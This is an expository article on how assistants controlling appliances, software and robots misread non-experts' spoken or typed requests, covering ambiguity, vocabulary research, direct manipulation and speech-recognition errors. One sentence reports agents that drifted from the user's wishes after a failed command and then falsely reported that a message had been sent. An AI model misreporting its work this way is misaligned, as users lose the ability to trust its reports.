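# Natural-language control of appliances, computers and robots by non-experts: how intent is misunderstood and how the harm can be limited

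## How a sentence becomes a machine's action

Natural-language control means operating a device, a program or a robot through ordinary speech or typed text instead of switches, menus or code. The software that takes the request and controls the device is called an assistant. Amazon launched its assistant Alexa in 2014, and people now give spoken or written orders to lamps, cars, office software and robots. Many newer assistants contain a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including commands for other software. Engineers call an assistant an agent when it chooses and carries out several steps to complete a task, using tools such as a calendar or a web browser.

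Many of the people giving the orders are non-experts, meaning that they cannot read or check the commands the system produces. Even a programmer who asks a robot arm to clear a bench is a non-expert if she doesn't know the arm's command language. Non-experts can judge how the machine interpreted their request only from what it reports and what visibly changes. Their intent is what they want to be true afterwards, including limits they would not think to state, such as leaving the freezer on. A system can miss these limits even when nobody is attacking it.

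### One request, from aim to report

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, used a model from research on human conversation to trace errors in a telephone system for booking meeting rooms. The caller turns a goal into a meaning, then words, then sound. The system works in the opposite direction. It picks out the speech in the incoming audio, recognises the words, parses them and interprets the result. An assistant that controls machines must then also plan an action, carry it out and report back. Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so later stages can treat an early error as valid input.

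Suppose a woman in her garden sees a lit window and says into her phone, "turn off the light in the bedroom". If the window belongs to the nursery, she has asked for the wrong light, and the one she saw will stay on even if every later stage works perfectly.

Even when the room is right, her words may not specify which light she means. She may want only the ceiling light off because her husband is reading by the bedside lamp, but "the light" does not tell the assistant that. If it switches off both, it has not disobeyed her.

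Then the machine has to recognise the speech. If the recogniser mistakes "bedroom" for "bathroom", it passes on a well-formed sentence about the wrong room. The booking system misrecognised "Thursday morning" as "Friday morning". Cutting the audio off too early causes a similar problem. "Turn off the light" is a complete sentence, so the text gives no sign that three words are missing.

Interpretation and grounding turn the sentence into an operation on a particular thing. Grounding here means tying the words to specific devices, files, objects, places and values (in the study of conversation, the same term means how two speakers establish that they have understood each other). *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a system that does this inside the home, without a cloud service. It identifies the room, then the device in that room, then the operation on that device. For this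 request the result might be `bedroom.light.turn_off()`. If someone has moved that lamp to the study without changing its label, the call is still valid but turns off the lamp in the study.

In the planning stage, the assistant chooses which calls to make and in what order. One call is enough here, but an assistant might instead cut the power to a switchable socket that feeds both the lamp and the alarm clock. The execution stage would then carry out that bad plan. Execution can also fail when the plan is good. For example, a radio message to the lamp may get lost even though the log of the home's control unit shows that the command was sent. A reporting stage that reads the log will then say that the light is off. If the report is wrong or leaves too much out, such as "done" with no room named, the woman in the garden will be relying on bad information.

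*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants in simulated homes, formally defines success at the end of this chain. The home consists of rooms and devices, and each device has a current state and a list of services it can perform. A control request succeeds if the final state meets the goal and the unrelated devices stay as they were. The second condition lets a program check one unspoken limit, that everything else should be left alone. This helps the husband reading his book only if someone has included his lamp in the goal.

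### Kinds of unclear request

Much of the trouble comes from the request itself, and researchers have not agreed on terms for it. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, found robotics papers that use ambiguity and uncertainty interchangeably, and others that overlook vagueness or treat it as part of one of the other two. They define an ambiguous expression as one with two or more distinct interpretations, a vague concept as one with no determinate boundary, and uncertainty as a state of incomplete knowledge, in this case the machine's. Two other terms are useful in practice. An underspecified request leaves out a detail the action needs or fails to rule out something the user would forbid. An infeasible request, as Derner (2026) defines it for robots in *CATWAY*, needs an object, location or capability that the robot lacks.

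| Term | In the home | With a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Turn off the light", in a home with two lights | "Pick up the apple on the table", with several apples there |
| Vagueness | "Make it a bit warmer" | "Clean this table thoroughly" |
| Underspecification | "Set brightness to 50%", with no room named | "Add the sauce", with nothing on whether to pour fast or slowly |
| Infeasible request | "Turn on the bedroom AC", where there is none | "Fetch my glasses from upstairs", to a robot that cannot climb stairs |
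| Uncertainty | "Lock the back door", when no sensor shows whether the door is shut | "Pick up the toy car from under the table", when the car is out of the robot's view |

The robot examples of ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty are from Sun and colleagues, and the household examples of ambiguity, vagueness and infeasibility are from Masood and colleagues. The brightness command is from *Talking to Assist*, a user guide to the voice assistant in Home Assistant, an open-source home-control program. When the command doesn't name a room, the assistant chooses the one where the microphone is, which is a sensible guess but wrong if the user means another room.

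Whether a request is ambiguous depends on the home as much as on the grammar. "Turn off the light" is clear in a flat with one lamp. Earlier requests can also make a request clear. *AmbiK* (2025), a collection of kitchen tasks for robots, gives the example of "Put the cup on the kitchen table", which should be clear straight after "Bring me the ceramic cup", even if there are several cups around.

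Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification also overlap. "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous in a room with several tables and vague about how close to move. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) lists "the large chair" as ambiguous because several chairs may count as large, so the vague adjective makes the request ambiguous. *AmbiK* uses the broadest definition, counting an instruction as ambiguous if any step of the plan allows several choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. This definition includes many underspecified instructions. Two systems that "detect ambiguity" may therefore be detecting different things, and their scores are hard to compare.

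These distinctions matter most when choosing a remedy. The robot that cannot see the toy car should move and look, as Sun and colleagues point out, but looking will not settle which of several rooms a user means by "another room". A complaint such as "the dining room feels like a steamer", from *SMH-Bench*, specifies no action, so the assistant has to find something that cools the room or ask the user.

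### Fixed lists and language models

Older assistants can carry out only the actions on a fixed list. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, a guide for developers who add functions to Alexa, defines an "intent" as an action that fulfils a spoken request. An intent in this sense is an entry in the developer's list, and it may not match what the user wants. An entry can have blanks, called slots, and the developer also lists sample utterances, which are phrases users are expected to say. For example, a trip planner might have an entry called PlanMyTrip with slots for the departure city, the destination and the date. "I want to visit Portland" would select that entry and fill in the destination.

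Home Assistant does much the same with sentence templates. One template for lights accepts "light up" or "illuminate", then an optional "the", then the name of a room. If a sentence fits no template, the assistant replies "Sorry, I couldn't understand that", and the guide warns that a small change in wording can cause this. If the sentence fits but the name does not, the assistant replies that it is not aware of any device called that. Users may well find both replies maddening, but both show that nothing has happened.

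Researchers on spoken dialogue call this a non-understanding, in which the system obtains no interpretation and has a record of the failure. In a misunderstanding, it obtains a wrong interpretation, and the error may never be discovered, according to *Miscommunication and error handling*, a thesis chapter. Fixed lists do not prevent misunderstandings. When 46 people tried the room-booking system, Bohus and Rudnicky counted non-understandings in 17.0% of 8,278 user turns and misunderstandings in 13.5%. Most of these errors began in speech recognition, which got about a quarter of the words wrong. Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2005, but a fixed list still only limits which wrong actions are possible, because the system can mistake one day on the list for another.

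A language-model assistant receives the user's sentence together with a description of the available functions, and it writes a call to one or more of them. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) explains that this approach replaced older systems because they coped badly with unusual phrasings and needed manual upkeep. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) recalls that developers had to anticipate exact phrases and maintain long lists of them. For Alexa+, the version built on language models, they describe what their service can do and leave the model to interpret the user's wording. A user can say "It's too bright to sleep in here", which names neither a lamp nor an action, and a language model can still produce the right call.

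A template matcher runs nothing when a request matches no template. The more flexible language model lacks this natural stopping point because it continues its input with likely text, and after a request and a list of functions, the likely text is a function call. Masood and colleagues show this with three small versions of the open model Qwen2.5 and a home with four devices: a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. For "turn on the bedroom AC", the largest version wrote a call to an air conditioner that did not exist, while the two smaller ones set the living-room thermostat, one to 24 degrees and the other to 26. For "turn off the light", all three switched off the living-room light, although the request did not specify which light.

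Software can easily block the call to the missing air conditioner by checking it against the list of installed devices. The thermostat and living-room calls would pass, because they are valid commands to devices that exist. The newer design fails this way without a visible sign, because the command is well formed, the device carries it out, and the assistant reports success. Only someone who knows what the user wanted can see the error, and a user in another room would miss it.

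The Qwen trial tested small models on only seven requests, so it gives little indication of how often such things happen. Larger models do better on part of the problem. In *MIST* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed only 10.6% of the cases that called for a clarifying question, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 93.3% of ambiguous requests. But when a device was absent, all the Gemini 2.5 models tested failed to report it more than 70% of the time. When Amazon announced Alexa+, it acknowledged that language models often answer the same question differently and sometimes hallucinate, that is, produce false content. It considered this tolerable in some chat but not in the control of home devices.

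A cautious model can also fail by not acting on requests it could carry out. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026), a test of models in a working home system, measures how many impossible requests set off at least one call on real hardware and plots that against accuracy on the possible ones. Either figure alone would mislead, since a model that never acts makes no errors on impossible requests.

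Some homes run both designs. Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* (2025) describes a setting that tries the built-in sentence matcher first and sends the request to a language model if nothing matches. This keeps routine commands predictable. But oddly worded commands, which are more likely to be misread, go to the language model, and it rarely fails to return an interpretation.

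### Misread, incomplete or badly executed

When a lamp, a file or a robot arm ends up in the wrong state, people tend to say that the machine misunderstood, but that word covers three separate faults. The system may misread the intent, as when the woman means the bedroom and the bathroom goes dark. It may read the intent correctly but incompletely, as when someone leaving on holiday says "turn off everything in the kitchen", the assistant does so, and the freezer thaws. Or it may understand the intent but carry it out wrongly. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), which tests agents on realistic software functions, gives an example of this third fault in the request "Make the Bathroom Light orange". According to the documentation, the agent should make sure the lamp is on before setting its colour. Agents built on Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, two capable models of 2025, chose the right lamp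 and colour but consistently left out the command to turn the lamp on.

One way to tell the faults apart is to imagine the system checking its reading with the user in plain words. If it asked "You want the bathroom light off?", the user would say no. If it asked "You want everything in the kitchen off, freezer included?", the user would say yes, except for the freezer. If it asked "You want the bathroom light orange?", the user would say yes, so the fault must lie in a later step. No single remedy fixes all three. Repeating the request back would catch the first fault, but it would catch the second only if the assistant spelled out what "everything" included, and it would not help with the third.

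These faults are not always easy to tell apart. If the bedroom has two lamps and the assistant picks the wrong one, the error could be called either a misreading or a badly filled gap. One fault can also lead to another. After a failed command, the agents in *Beyond Perfect APIs* often kept trying until their actions no longer matched what the user had wanted, and then falsely reported that a message had been sent.

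A system can reach the correct final state by taking wrong steps. Given "good night, secure the front door", the largest Qwen model produced a command to unlock the door and then a command to lock it. A test that compares only final states, as *SMH-Bench* does for device control, would probably pass that sequence, even though running it would leave the door briefly unlocked at night.

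## What users know and can put into words

Users of a voice assistant have to know what it can do, put what they want into words and judge afterwards whether they got it, even though they need no manual because they already speak the language. A smart speaker gives them little help with any of these tasks.

### A device with no visible controls

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, describe two gulfs between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the commands the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between the machine's state and the person's judgement of whether the goal has been reached. In one of their examples, a user wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the current level. She has to read it, wait, read it again and work out the rate in her head. She would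 not have to do this if the gauge showed the rate.

A thermostat dial has printed numbers and a pointer, so anyone can see the range of settings and which one is in force. A speaker that controls the same heating shows neither. Its user cannot see whether it controls the heating at all, whether it can heat one room alone, or whether it would accept "until ten o'clock". After she says "make it warmer", the room may take half an hour to warm up, and until then only the spoken reply can tell her what changed. If the reply is "OK", she doesn't know whether the target rose by one degree or by five, or in which room.

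Hutchins and colleagues attribute much of the difference to two ways of building an interface. One is a conversation, in which user and system exchange sentences about a world the interface doesn't show. The other is a model world, in which the screen shows the objects and the user acts on them, for example by dragging a file into a folder. In a model world, users can't select an object that doesn't exist. Masood and colleagues could ask their test home for a bedroom air conditioner it didn't have, but they couldn't have tapped one on a screen that listed the installed devices. Many assistants come with a phone app that has such a list, which narrows both gulfs for people who open it.

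### One thing, many names

Users who know exactly what they want still have to find a word for it. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues studied which words people choose spontaneously in five areas where computers might serve them (*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, 1987). In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

*Statistical Semantics* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1983), an earlier paper by the same team, describes the method used with four groups of people. Secretarial and high school students wrote instructions telling another typist how to make the corrections marked on a page. University students described everyday things so that a person or a computer could guess them. Homemakers sorted items from a swap-or-sale noticeboard into categories, and cooks of varying skill gave index words for recipes. The researchers reduced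 each answer to a single word or short phrase and counted matches.

| People and task | Two people chose the same word | Best single name matches a user's word | One of the best three names matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 students, 25 kinds of text correction | 11% | 19% | 42% |
| 337 students, 50 common things | 12% | 26% | 42% |
| 30 homemakers, 64 items for swap or sale | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 24 cooks, 188 recipes | 18% | 31% | 58% |

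For the last two columns, the team picked the most popular names from half of the answers and tested them on the other half, so the figures are slightly lower than they could be with more data.

The agreement figure also shows how well a designer can expect to do by choosing a name intuitively, since the designer is in effect one more person choosing a word. When two people agree 16% of the time, the designer's choice can be expected to miss more than four users in five. Even the best possible name suits at most 40% of users. If shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on of all users choose each of the possible words, the chance that two people agree is p₁² + p₂² + p₃² and so on. The square of the largest share cannot exceed that sum, so the largest share cannot exceed the sum's square root, which is 40% when the sum is 16%.

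Expertise did not make people more likely to choose the same words. When cooking teachers chose index words for other experts, two teachers agreed 11% of the time, while novices choosing words for other novices agreed 32% of the time. Individual students were also inconsistent, using the same verb in only 34% of cases when they met the same kind of text correction twice.

One remedy is to let the system recognise many names for each thing. *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"* (Durusau, 2010) quotes the opening of the 1987 paper, which claims that rich lists of aliases, weighted by how often people use them, can raise success rates by a factor of three to five. But adding aliases also makes commands more ambiguous. In the typing study, people used "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 times for transposing it, 30 times each for inserting and moving it, and 22 times for deleting it.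 A system that accepts "change" for all five operations will reject fewer users, but the word alone will not identify which operation they want.

Furnas and colleagues gave 25 people full descriptions of everyday things, averaging eight words each, and they correctly identified the thing described about 80% of the time. A person with ordinary knowledge of the world can learn far more from a whole phrase than from a keyword. An assistant built on a language model can use the whole phrase too, which is a large part of its advantage over a list of names.

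*Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports that word choice varies a great deal between conversations but little within one, because partners settle on a shared way of seeing a thing and mark it by repeating the same term. The students in the typing study wrote to an imaginary colleague who never replied, so they had no chance to settle on shared terms. An assistant would give a user that chance if it repeated her own name for a lamp and remembered it the next week, but not if it answered "the reading light" with "turning off Lamp 2".

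People can also learn the machine's words. In the text editor used at Bell Laboratories, the command name matched the students' favourite verb for only one of the 25 kinds of correction. Yet in a follow-up that Furnas and colleagues describe, beginners had no initial trouble learning the editor. The vocabulary problem is worst for people who never try to learn a machine's commands, such as a guest in someone else's house or a child who wants the music louder.

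### Which sentences will it accept?

In *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* (1965), William Watt of the US National Bureau of Standards describes a difficulty with any machine that understands some English but not all of it. He imagines an American archaeologist whose French colleague speaks just enough English to discuss archaeology. The American starts with short sentences. When one works, he tries a similar one, then a slightly harder one, until he gets a blank look. He expects each sentence to work because it resembles one that did. Every sentence he tries is correct English, so he cannot tell from the sentence itself that his colleague will not understand it.

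Watt concluded that people would find it easier to stay within an artificial programming language than within a fragment of their own language. Programmers know when they are inventing a new expression, but English speakers have no sense of doing so when they move from "Is a neuron here?" to "Is there a neuron here?" or "Do you see anything in the way of a neuron here?" Watt said he knew of no experiment to confirm this, though he thought one would be easy to devise.

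Watt (1968), in *Habitability*, introduced the term "habitable" for a language whose users can express themselves without straying into sentences it does not allow. In 1965 he had hoped to achieve this by working out which variations people were most likely to try and building them in. By 1968 he thought the set of all appropriate English sentences would be impossibly large for any subject of interest. He also recognized that people rely on the situation to convey part of their meaning, so a grammar of correct sentences would not be enough.

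Engineers tried to widen the range of phrasings a system accepts. *Human Engineering For Applied Natural Language Processing* (Hendrix, 1977) describes LIFER, which corrected spelling and accepted incomplete sentences. Casual users could add their own synonyms and paraphrases, and could ask in English what phrasings the system accepted. Alexa's lists of sample utterances and Home Assistant's sentence templates belong to the same line of work and, like LIFER, can fail on phrasings they don't cover.

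Language models largely remove this boundary. A user can phrase the neuron question in any of Watt's three ways, and the model will handle it much the same. But Watt's list of likely variations also includes changing the noun, with "Is a zeppelin here?" as the furthest case, and the problem is that a language model accepts that question just as readily. The equivalent in a home is the request for the missing bedroom air conditioner.

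Older systems accepted only certain wordings, and a user learned roughly which ones after a few replies such as "Sorry, I couldn't understand that." When a language model turns every sentence into some action, she has to check whether the action is right. She can do that at once for a lamp in front of her. If an alarm is set for five in the afternoon instead of five in the morning, she finds out when she oversleeps. A misread "if" or "when" in a standing rule may go unnoticed for weeks.

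### Is ordinary language a good way to give orders?

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it misguided to program machines in natural language. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he argues that communicating across an interface is itself work, and that changing the interface can increase the work for both the human and the machine. He is responding to people who resent the care that programming demands and want machines that accept their native language, because they assume that the human has less to do if the machine does more.

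Dijkstra's deeper argument is that formal notation helps the person who writes it, because its few simple rules exclude all sorts of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. Early programmers wrote in machine code, where nearly any slip produced a valid instruction and a wrong answer. Later languages had more redundancy, so many slips produced an error message instead. Dijkstra considered this real progress, but noted that some users hated it because they found error messages more annoying than wrong results. He thought the naturalness people praise in ordinary language amounts to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

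Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to make as to use. Engineers have since built assistants that take such orders, but his worry about using them still applies, because a slip in a request to a language-model assistant tends to produce a valid command and a wrong result, much as it does in machine code. This matters little for "turn off the kitchen light", where the order is short and the result is easy to see, but a good deal for a request with several conditions and an exception, which is close to being a program.

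Dijkstra also commented on MIRFAC, a programming system that used plain English and standard mathematical notation. He imagined someone who understands the problem but not programming and has to check the program. He expected the familiar words to mislead this reader, who would probably be satisfied on recognising the problem. The common remedy of showing users a plan in plain English carries the same risk, though experiments are needed to establish how often users miss errors in a preview.

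The best reply to Dijkstra is that formal notation protects only those who can write it. Watt had made this point in 1965 when he listed reasons for wanting English as a control language. Some instructions are better expressed in English, and many people who need the machine are at a point in their careers where they cannot take time off to learn a programming language. If they cannot use English, they will ask a programmer or do without rather than write a correct program themselves.

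This reply is stronger for people who cannot use a screen or a menu. A blind person cannot see a row of icons, and someone who cannot lift an arm cannot turn a dial on the wall. For them, a spoken order that sometimes goes wrong may be the only way to close the blinds without calling another person. Speech is no more precise for these users, and they may have no other way to check the result, so the device's spoken report has to be good. Speech also cannot be the only means of control, because some people have trouble speaking.

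### Tools or assistants

A second argument was about how much the machine should do on its own. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces with three properties, which Hutchins and colleagues quote. The object of interest stays on display, the user acts on it physically or with labelled buttons instead of typing complex commands, and each action is quick, small and reversible, with an effect the user sees immediately. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents. The two debated in public twice in 1997, and a magazine printed the exchange (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

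One of the debates took place at the CHI 97 conference (1997). According to the conference's advance notice, the case against agents was that they work autonomously, while most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, which direct manipulation provides best. Maes argued that ordinary people face more information and more chores than they can manage by hand, so they need to delegate some. She did not propose to abolish direct manipulation for the rest.

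Direct manipulation has its own weaknesses, which Hutchins and colleagues acknowledged even though they admired it. A repetitive job is easier to describe once than to perform a hundred times. Pictures are poor at distinguishing one particular thing from a whole class of things, whereas a phrase like "every invoice from March" does it easily. Pointing also makes the user responsible for precision, so typing a number may work better than dragging a slider. And direct manipulation doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the task. A person who can't tell whether a damp bathroom needs heat or ventilation gains little from having a good dial for each, but she could describe the damp to an assistant.

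Designers can choose how users give commands separately from how many decisions the machine makes, but the debate treated these as one choice. The sentence "Delete the file called budget" leaves the machine almost nothing to decide, while a button marked "tidy my inbox" may start an agent that makes dozens of decisions. The user's control depends on how many decisions she hands over and how soon she sees the results. Horvitz proposed resolving the dispute by combining automated services with direct manipulation, and illustrated this with Lookout, a system for scheduling and managing meetings. Much current software follows this pattern, with a chat box beside a document or calendar that the user can still edit by hand.

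However, natural language changes what people think they are dealing with. In *Direct manipulation*, a commentary on the Xerox Star, an early office computer, Johnson and Roberts observe that direct manipulation encourages users to think of a system as a tool. Natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant, an agent or a coworker. People expect a hammer to do only what their hand does, but they expect a coworker to have common sense and to know, for example, that the freezer should stay on.

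### What lay users expect

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 users of phone assistants such as Siri and found that they expected far more than the systems could do. Joking replies had led some to overestimate the assistant's intelligence, and users had few ways to discover its actual abilities. Many fell back on simple jobs, such as setting a timer while their hands were busy. Luger and Sellen described the problem in terms of Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation. A group of 14 cannot show how common these experiences were, and the assistants were of an older kind, but smart speakers still give users few visible cues about what they can do.

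In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) watched ten people without expertise in AI write English instructions, or prompts, for a chatbot that was meant to guide someone through a recipe. The chatbot was built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The participants fixed problems as they arose instead of testing systematically, and they drew general conclusions from a single success or failure. They also instructed the model as they would a person, which often led them astray. Current models follow instructions far better, so many of the particular failures will have gone. But better models don't stop people generalising from one trial, which can cause problems in a home. For example, someone who says "turn off everything downstairs" while the freezer is unplugged for cleaning could wrongly conclude that the command is always safe.

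Norman's gulfs begin with a user whose goal is clear enough to act on. Subramonyam and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that with language models the difficulty often starts earlier, because the user may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect from the output. Someone who says "get the living room ready for guests" may have no lighting level in mind, may not know that the assistant could also start the music and lower the blinds, and may recognise what she wanted only when she sees the room. The paper derives these three difficulties from theory and does not measure how often each occurs. Its analysis explains why a system that perfectly recognised stated wishes would still disappoint people, since they form part of the wish in response to the result.

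People also take fluent replies as evidence of competence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people judged whether a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Their judgements were more accurate when the wording reflected the model's own confidence.

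Wording can change what people do as well as what they believe. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some with and some without answers from a fictional search engine. When the answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Both experiments concern answers to questions, so the figures may not apply to thermostats, but the mechanism probably does to some extent. The confirmation "I've set the bedroom to 21 degrees for the night" is just as fluent when the user meant a different room.

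Direct comparisons of language with graphical control are scarcer, and the most useful one tests a combination of the two. *DirectGPT* (Masson et al., 2024) added direct manipulation to ChatGPT, so that people could select part of a text, program or drawing and apply a command to it. They finished editing tasks 50% faster than with ordinary ChatGPT and used half as many prompts. The prompts were also 72% shorter, because people could select the part they meant instead of describing it. The study compared the combination only with chat, so it does not show whether a conventional menu would have done as well.

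### When to speak and when to point

Speech works well for requests that are quick to say but slow to carry out by hand. "Turn off every light upstairs except the landing" specifies a set and an exception in one sentence, and would take several taps on a screen. Speech also suits people whose hands are occupied, such as a cook covered in dough, and people who know what they want but not which menu contains it. It is good for exact values that users already have in mind, such as 21 degrees or a quarter past six, provided the system repeats them back. Users who have no idea which control would help can start with a complaint, such as the room being too bright to sleep in.

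A dial or slider is better when a user will know the right value only on seeing or hearing it. To dim a lamp by voice, she has to say "a bit lower", wait, and say it again, and each time the assistant has to guess how much a bit is. With a slider, she can watch the light as it changes and move back if she goes too far. Hutchins and colleagues would say the slider has a short articulatory distance, which means that the form of the action (moving down) resembles what it expresses (less light) and so needs no interpretation.

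When users don't know what is available, a list helps them more than a prompt to say anything. A washing machine with 14 programmes should display their names, because few people could guess them and listening to a list of 14 is tedious. Pointing works best when several similar things are within reach or in view. In a bedroom with two lamps, "the light" could mean either one, but the user can tap the one by the door to show which they mean.

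Designers can also use language to narrow the options, then let the user point to the one she means. Furnas and colleagues modelled this in 1983 as a "menu-on-the-fly", in which the user types any word and the system lists the things people most often mean by it. They assumed that she would then pick the right one without error. That assumption is fair when she is choosing between two lamps she can see, but weaker when she is choosing between two files with nearly the same name.

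## Hearing the command

A spoken command reaches the assistant mixed with the other sounds in the room. Before the assistant can interpret the command, it must detect that someone is speaking to it and then turn the speech into text.

### Waking by accident

Most smart speakers wait for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A program on the device scores how closely incoming sound matches that word, and the device starts listening for a command when the score exceeds a set threshold. The detector in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) scores a 1.5-second stretch of sound ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. Its developers chose the threshold that missed the fewest real wake words while causing at most one false alarm in two hours of other speech.

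Suppose a wake-word detector gives a score of 0.60 to a woman saying "Alexa" over a running tap and 0.65 to a television character saying "Alexandria". Any threshold low enough to accept her will also accept the television. Lowering the threshold catches more faint or slurred wake words but causes more false activations, and only a better detector reduces both kinds of error. Researchers often quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false activations are equally frequent. *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection* (2025) also plots the curve of both error rates across thresholds, because the equal error rate alone is a poor guide to performance at the stricter settings a noisy home may need.

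Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured how often smart speakers of the time activated by accident. They played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, twice, to speakers running Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana, and filmed the lights that signal an activation. The worst rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. Most of the passages that triggered a device did so in fewer than a quarter of the trials, and many did not clearly resemble the wake word, so a household could hardly learn which phrases to avoid. On some devices, one false activation in ten lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough for a whole command.

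Public counts of this kind are scarce for current smart speakers. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) describes manufacturers adding a second check of the wake word on their own servers, and newer software also tries to judge whether the words were meant for the device. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) recommends one threshold for ordinary rooms and a higher one where a television is often on. The system's combined score for precision and recall fell from 0.99 with one person speaking and little noise to 0.88 with four people and a lot of noise, though the harder test contained only an hour or two of speech addressed to the device. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested a filter on cases that an earlier system had got wrong. The filter accepted 70% of the genuine requests and stopped 40% of the unintended ones, so it is useful as an additional check but still makes many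 errors of both kinds.

So far the complaints have mostly been about privacy. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a claim that its assistant had recorded private conversations after such "false accepts", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval. A false activation changes something in the home only if the recogniser then interprets what it hears as a command.

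### Wrong words and wrong commands

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. *Speaking to the Edge* (Hewitt, 2026), a doctoral thesis on voice control without a cloud service, gives an example in which "push up the smart blind inside please" was transcribed as "what an unfortunate accident push up this mob blind inside please". The transcript contains two substitutions and four insertions for seven spoken words, an error rate of 86%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

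The measure gives every word the same weight. If a recogniser drops "please" from "please do not open the window", the assistant still leaves the window closed. If it drops "not", the window opens. If it writes "fifty" for "fifteen" in "dim the lamp to fifteen percent", the lamp is far too bright. Each of these transcripts has one error in six words and scores 16.7%.

Hewitt's lists of common errors contain both sorts. "Room" for "rooms" and "minutes" for "mins" rarely matter. But Amazon's transcription service wrote "mute" for "unmute" 65 times, and the large version of Whisper, an open recogniser from OpenAI, did so 17 times. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, report a transcript that turned "no I can" into "no I can't". They therefore measured distorted meaning as well as the conventional error rate, and the two can differ widely. On Chinese speech mixed with English,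 the recogniser Nova 2 had a conventional error rate of 33.7% and a meaning error rate of 68.4%.

Even a low word error rate can cause mistakes in many commands. Hewitt's commands averaged just over eight words, and the large Whisper model had an error rate of 3.0% in a quiet room. At that rate, if errors are independent, the probability of getting every word of an eight-word command right is 0.97⁸, or about 78%.

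But errors are not independent. They cluster in noisy moments and in particular voices. In the extreme case, three commands in a hundred could be wrong in every word and the other 97 perfect. The word error rate would still be 3%, but 97% of commands would be intact. The calculation also leaves out inserted words, treats "the" as being as hard to hear as a lamp's name, and counts a lost "please" as a failure. The 78% is best taken as a warning against assuming that a 3% word error rate means a 3% command error rate.

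### Commands spoken in a room

Hewitt recorded 34 people reading generated commands for about fifty kinds of household action, some 13,500 utterances in all. She placed microphones at several distances and recorded in quiet, with music, with noise from household activity and with a television on. She then compared two sizes of Whisper running on a local computer with the cloud services of Amazon and Google. With a cheap programmable microphone half a metre away, the error rate over all conditions was 6.5% for the large Whisper, 6.6% for Amazon's service, 9.9% for the small Whisper and 14.1% for Google's service.

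Distance mattered more than the choice between the two best recognisers. The large Whisper model's error rate rose from 6.5% at half a metre to 12.6% at one metre, 17.4% at two and a half and 28.4% at six. Hewitt considers distances over two and a half metres untypical, which seems optimistic for a smart speaker on a kitchen shelf. The microphone made less difference. Error rates ranged from 5.3% to 9.2% among phones and tablets on the table in front of the reader.

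Music and household noise raised the error rate by only about one percentage point over the quiet-room figure, but television raised it from 3.0% to 11.0%. Most of the extra errors were insertions, which rose from 73 to 1,184, because the recogniser usually recognised the command but also transcribed the programme. In one transcript, "make the downstairs bright" appears between remarks about musical boxes and Dartmoor prison.

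The speakers were adults reading prepared sentences in a single room, without moving about. People who make up their own commands hesitate and correct themselves, so commands could easily be harder to recognize in a real home.

### Who is misheard

Error rates differ widely between speakers, which averages don't show. In Hewitt's tests, the large Whisper model made errors on 1.8% of one woman's words and 19.1% of another's. Every system made more errors with non-native speakers, although the sample included only five such speakers.

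Koenecke and colleagues drew wide attention to unequal speech recognition in 2020, when they compared Black and white speakers in the United States. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) still lists lower accuracy for African American English among the known disparities. Tay and colleagues recently tested seven recognisers, including the large Whisper model, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, on speech from other groups. The table gives the recognisers' lowest and highest error rates.

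| Speakers | English, word errors | Chinese, character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Non-native accents in English, regional accents in Mandarin | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
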